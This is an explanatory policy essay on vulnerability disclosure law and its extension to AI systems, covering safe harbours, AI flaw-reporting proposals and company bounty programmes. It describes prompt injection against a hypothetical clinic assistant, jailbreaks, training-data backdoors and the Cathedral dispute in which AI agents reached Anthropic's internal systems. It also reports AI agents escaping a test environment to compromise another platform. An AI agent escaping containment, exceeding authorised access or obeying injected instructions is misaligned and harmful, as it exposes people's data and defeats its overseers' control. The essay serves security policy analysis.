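Lithuania's law, as summarised by HackerOne, gives researchers only a narrow exemption. They may not disrupt the system, guess passwords or look at data they do not need. They must stop searching once they find a vulnerability, and must report their results to the national cyber security centre or the organisation concerned within 24 hours of starting the search. That deadline suits somebody who stumbles on a flaw like the one in the booking software, but is much harder to meet for a researcher who needs weeks to understand a complicated product.

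Belgium and Portugal also attach conditions, including a duty to report and a ban on going further than the test requires. A Belgian researcher needs the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal prohibits any financial gain beyond normal professional pay.

The American policy resembles the Dutch model more than the Belgian one because it consists of instructions to federal prosecutors. It tells them not to bring CFAA charges over access that was solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. The researcher must have tried to avoid harm and must use the results mainly to improve security. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. *Escaping the Doom Loop*, a Google paper, welcomes the policy and calls for the same approach at state level and in other countries.

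These reforms are not evidence that the Recommendation worked. The Lithuanian law and the American policy came before it, and Portugal made its change in the decree that put an EU cybersecurity directive into national law. The reforms do show that the OECD was too pessimistic about legislation, because a statute can list what a researcher must not do instead of describing good practice completely.

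Legal protection for researchers still tends to end at national borders. Rampášek, Andraško and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting for vulnerabilities*, call for European protection to replace the present patchwork. In 2021 the OECD suggested adding safe harbours to the Budapest Convention. This would address the problem more directly, because many national hacking laws follow that treaty. The United Nations has not gone as far. Under its norm on reporting vulnerabilities, states "could consider" legal protection for researchers and penetration testers, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm J*. Interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), a guide to implementing the norm, treats legal protection as one of the basic steps for any government.

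Countries would also need to agree on who counts as acting in good faith. The *gfcrc* project, which grew out of a workshop that Tarah Wheeler ran at the OECD in July 2022, is working on a common definition. It is also working on a code of conduct for researchers and advice for owners. The definition would have no legal force by itself, but prosecutors and legislators could use it.

### The case against testing without permission

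In 2021, the OECD wrote that reducing security risk cannot justify breaking the law, especially when testing harms other people, and that researchers who test somebody else's system accept the risk of a lawsuit. For example, a careless test could crash a clinic's server or put patients' records on a stranger's laptop. Even a harmless test can cost the clinic money if its staff mistake it for an attack.

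Supporters of legal protection can reply that it need only cover what is necessary to show the flaw. Bernat sets the same limit in the 2023 guidance, and the Lithuanian conditions turn it into rules that a court could apply. The limit does not remove the risk of accidents, but it gives courts a reason to treat a researcher who opened one record differently from one who copied thousands. Criminals will test the system with or without permission, so a ban on research mostly deters people who would have reported what they found.

 

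It can be hard to judge how much testing is necessary. In 2017 a Danish citizen noticed that anyone who typed a birth date into a form on Frederiksberg Municipality's website could access a resident's personal information. He automated the process to demonstrate the flaw and reported it. The service provider quietly fixed the website and reported him to the police. One lookup would have proved that the flaw existed, but automating the lookups showed that somebody could harvest the data on a large scale. A municipality would want to know both when deciding how urgently to act, but automated testing exposes more people's information.

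A dispute in October 2026 raised the same question with much more at stake. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found ways into the AI company Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access. The fullest account, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, draws on the Washington Post's reporting (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

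Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic, it tried for several days to break into the company's own software, failed, and turned to business tools that Anthropic buys from other firms. It used flaws in those tools to reach meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic said that the systems also held some business contact details and basic account records, but that Cathedral had not accessed customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, or the models' code or weights.

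Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and accessed as little data as possible. Both companies had an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic had reason to play down an intrusion.

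The test was useful. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation and said the researchers had found significant problems that Anthropic could have managed better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

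The objection about harm to others also applies here. The salary details belonged to employees who had not agreed to the test, and the software belonged to suppliers that Anthropic's bounty rules could not bind. In 2021 the OECD advised owners to leave other firms' components out of a disclosure policy unless those firms agree. If Anthropic's rules excluded such components, Cathedral lost the programme's protection when it changed targets. Even if the rules included them, the suppliers could still object.

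Cathedral's defence that its access was necessary depends on how much its agents opened. One harmless file from each system would probably have been enough to prove access, and reading through salaries or internal conversations would have gone further than necessary. A complete log of the agents' activity could show whether they did this, but Anthropic says that Cathedral's disclosure was incomplete. Researchers who want the law to protect proportionate testing need to keep such a log and submit it with their report.

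## Applying the Recommendation to flaws in AI systems

The 2021 Overview listed "Artificial Intelligence and vulnerabilities" in an annex of possible future work. The OECD now states on its digital security page that its principles on secure design, co-ordinated disclosure and protection for researchers "apply equally to AI models and the products built on them". It wants governments to adapt existing frameworks where they fall short "rather than build parallel regimes". But it concedes that nobody can fully verify an AI system's behaviour by reading its code, and that conventional patches do not always work.

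*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security reporting, argues instead that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. Either view can be right, depending on the flaw.

### Three flaws in one assistant

Suppose the booking company from the earlier example adds an AI assistant to its dental software. The assistant answers patients' questions, reads their messages and moves their appointments. The company licenses the underlying model from an AI developer, and each clinic decides which records the assistant may open.

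The first flaw is an ordinary bug, like the one in the booking page, that lets one patient open another's conversations with the assistant. This is a code vulnerability, the booking company is the code owner, and a patch will fix it. According to the OECD, many AI-related security incidents still have familiar causes such as software vulnerabilities, excessive permissions and stolen credentials.

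In the second case, somebody sends the clinic a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and reveals other patients' details. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The OECD warns that it blurs the distinction between data and instructions, so anything an AI system reads can carry an attack. The assistant's susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability under the Recommendation because it is a technical weakness that an attacker can exploit to do damage, even if the code contains no errors.

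The third flaw is bad advice, which can occur without an attacker. The assistant tells a patient with a spreading infection to wait a week, or gives worse advice to people who write in Turkish than to people who write in English. Such advice could hurt patients more than a leaked phone number would. However, the definition that Bernat reproduces covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit, so bad advice is an AI flaw but not a vulnerability, even when the OECD's principles are applied "equally" to AI models.

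Jailbreaks, in which a user uses prompts to make a model produce material its developer forbids, are harder to classify. The glossary of the 2021 Overview limits vulnerabilities to weaknesses that cause damage by affecting the availability, integrity or confidentiality of a digital resource, and most jailbreaks affect none of these. The Recommendation's definition has no such limit, so a government could treat a jailbreak that helps someone commit fraud as a vulnerability.

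The definition also does not specify who or what exploits a vulnerability. In July 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised another company's AI platform. The OECD treats this as it would any other digital security incident.

### Who has to fix a model

The 2021 glossary describes code owners as those who developed the faulty layer of code, are best placed to fix it, or both. With prompt injection, these may be different firms. The AI developer trained the model that follows the hidden text, but the booking company can act sooner by letting the assistant open only the record of the patient it is serving. A clinic that gave the assistant access to every file when it needed only the calendar has its own system vulnerability.

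Bernat's guidance on components fits this case fairly well. The researcher reports to the booking company, which brings in the AI developer just as it would the supplier of a faulty calendar component. The guidance is less helpful if each firm thinks the other is better placed to act.

Both may have a point, because how serious the flaw is depends on the product. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that hidden instructions may not matter in a basic chatbot but do matter in one with access to email or a calendar. They report that Microsoft's bounty programme excluded prompt injection unless it gave access to privileged information from other users. A model developer could therefore reject a report that the booking company has to take seriously.

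### What counts as a fix

Under the Recommendation, a code owner can resolve a vulnerability with any appropriate mitigation, including a workaround, and does not have to eliminate the flaw. This suits AI systems, because retraining a model often only makes a failure rarer. But if the failure can still occur, it is hard to decide when the vulnerability has been resolved.

A low failure rate protects patients more when no attacker is searching for the remaining failures. If hidden instructions succeed in 60% of attempts and retraining cuts this to 2%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Restricting the assistant's access to records would protect patients much better. But if retraining reduced the rate of bad dental advice by the same proportion, it would spare 29 out of every 30 patients who would otherwise have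 received it.

Repairs to a model are also hard to check from outside. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and that once the developer changes the model, nobody can reproduce the original problem. Later training can bring the problem back. They propose keeping the evidence from each accepted report and repeating the test periodically. A code owner would then have to keep working on each vulnerability indefinitely after repairing it.

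Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. These developers can publish a corrected version, but they cannot update the copies on other people's computers or the new models that others have built from them. A clinic running an old copy has a good reason to replace it if hidden instructions could expose patients' data, but someone who downloaded the model to produce forbidden material has a good reason to keep it. For that kind of misuse, the flaw is a forever-day even if the developer does everything right.

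Some flaws enter a model through its training data. The OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a guest post that gives its authors' own views, describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. An attacker who publishes such documents online could affect several developers' models at once, without breaking into any of them. Each developer would have to find and repair the backdoor in its own model, and detection methods do not yet work reliably on all models.

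### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues want a separate process for problems that do not count as vulnerabilities. They cite cases that the existing system handled badly. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, had recognised only two entries concerning machine learning. CERT, a vulnerability co-ordinator, issued a warning note about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw received no catalogue number. Journalists had uncovered racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, but had no formal channel for reporting it. These examples show that the catalogue was a poor fit for such problems, though not how often reports are mishandled.

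Under one proposal, a flaw is unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Each developer would set out the intent and scope in an extended model card, a public document describing the model. A researcher would submit sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The developer would check the samples and accept or reject the report, and the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. If the developer's defence relied on confidential data, the panel could examine the data in private.

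This process would suit the assistant's bad advice, provided that the developer had promised in the card that answers would be equally good in English and Turkish. Because all such models make mistakes, the researcher would need a fair sample showing a pattern, unless the developer considers the mistake unacceptable even once.

The scheme's weakness is that the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a company can exclude many flaws from reporting by releasing a base model for others to build on. They propose adding any widespread use of a general-purpose model to its scope, whether or not the developer planned for it, but they don't set a threshold for "widespread". The panel would also depend on developers agreeing to respect its rulings.

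A fair process does little to help researchers who lose their accounts for testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and drew on their own and colleagues' experience. They knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Where companies offered a safe harbour, it generally covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

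Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample of experiences is imperfect, since it came from informal discussions and left out people whom the rules had deterred from starting research. The companies' written terms are stronger evidence because anyone could read them.

They ask companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits against researchers who follow the disclosure policy, and the company would not be the only judge of good faith. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. In return, researchers would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, though the OECD's guidance sets no default period.

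The main objection is that a researcher testing a model's safeguards looks much like a person trying to misuse it. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so misuse would remain punishable. Later review works better for embarrassing or biased answers than for dangerous technical instructions, because a ruling cannot undo their release. Approval in advance is safer in those cases, though a company could choose partners who rarely criticise it. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in a June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but had not yet done so for AI safety research.

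Protected researchers still need to know where to send a report. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable, and their broad definition of a flaw informed a reporting tool the following year. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and that one form had seven fields while another had 53. They also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected several models.

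Their tool covers every kind of flaw. The researcher first states whether harm has already occurred, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so the tool directs these cases to the proper authorities instead of taking the report. This is an exception to the OECD's advice that researchers document a flaw clearly. For other flaws, the researcher fills in six to 30 fields and can send one machine-readable report to many developers, co-ordinators and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) contains a similar idea, in which companies and agencies subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of harm.

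The tool does part of a co-ordinator's job, but it cannot settle a dispute or organise a joint repair. Researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, which helped improve the form. Whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs is still unknown. Sending a report to dozens of recipients increases the risk of a leak. The tool does not store reports centrally by default, which removes one target for thieves, but it cannot protect the recipients' inboxes.

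### What companies accepted in 2026

Most company channels still focused on security. The table combines the survey by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues with the terms OpenAI (2026) published in March for its new safety bounty.

| Channel | What it accepts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's own systems only |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities, including three of four categories of prompt attack | Content violations go to other channels |
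| OpenAI's security bounty | Vulnerabilities | OpenAI's own systems only |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | No provision for publishing reports or sharing them with other organisations |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Abuse and safety risks, even if they are not vulnerabilities | General jailbreaks excluded; some private programmes cover them |

OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to covering the broader idea of a flaw. It covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating chance results, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in ten would still be expected to succeed against 100 of 1,000 users. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Biased advice would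 often fail that test because fixing it may require retraining. Rewards go up to $7,500, SecurityWeek reported, and OpenAI decides whether to pay.

Legal protection for researchers has also widened. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party takes legal action against them. Bernat asks code owners for similar support. Each company can make these promises only for AI systems that it owns or controls, so the booking company could authorise tests of its assistant but not of the AI developer's model.

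According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne had asked the US Justice Department to clarify how its 2022 policy on good-faith research applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits when more companies invite researchers, but the policy's wording supports Cohen's claim. The policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which does not include bad medical advice from an AI system.

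Anthropic's disclosure policy has a similar gap. According to CyberScoop, the policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A researcher who studies bias could follow every other rule and still not meet that definition.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems now also find vulnerabilities in other people's work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). HAWK's designers built it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a selection process at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

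Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, which the model did. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength means doubling the key size, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

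Disclosure went smoothly. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers helped to verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026), and then withdrew HAWK from the selection. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) concludes that the evaluation process worked as it should. That is fair, but the conditions were unusually easy because no product used HAWK. No system owner had to install a fix, and attackers had nothing to gain from the flaw.

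The case weakens the OECD's assumption that people able to find vulnerabilities are scarce. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The work cost $100,000, too much for a hobbyist but affordable for a company or a criminal group.

Checking the results has become the harder part. The model also improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that was weakened by using seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model took about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the attack. The attack on HAWK was much easier to verify because it runs from start to finish on a computer. Anthropic writes that software security teams already struggle to check and fix all the bugs that models find. It sells the model and gives no totals for bugs found or fixed,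 but its own month of checking makes the claim credible.

Bernat's advice to treat all reports "with equal attention and respect" will be hard for a small company to follow if hundreds arrive at once. The guidance also says that researchers should supply material that lets the owner reproduce a flaw and that owners should deal with the greatest risks first, and both become more important in that case. An owner could reasonably require a working demonstration with any AI-generated report of a software bug. An attacker could also use the demonstration, so the owner would need a secure way to receive it.

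AI can speed up checking and repair too, but clinics still have to install each patch without disrupting their work, and a rushed update can go badly wrong, as the outages of November 2026 showed. The Recommendation defines a researcher as an individual or organisation, so whoever runs an AI agent is responsible for making sure that it does no more than necessary to demonstrate a flaw. The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether an agent kept to that limit.

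The time available for co-ordination may also shrink. Another post on the OECD's AI policy site argues that the case for keeping a vulnerability secret until users can patch is stronger when very few people know of it. Secrecy protects users less if an attacker can rent a similar model and find the same flaw. The HAWK case does not show how often that happens, and the secret there held for at least four weeks. The OECD's "reasonable amount of time" allows shorter deadlines, but some repairs, particularly in hardware, cannot be made faster. Owners of such products may more often have to warn users and offer a workaround before a patch exists.
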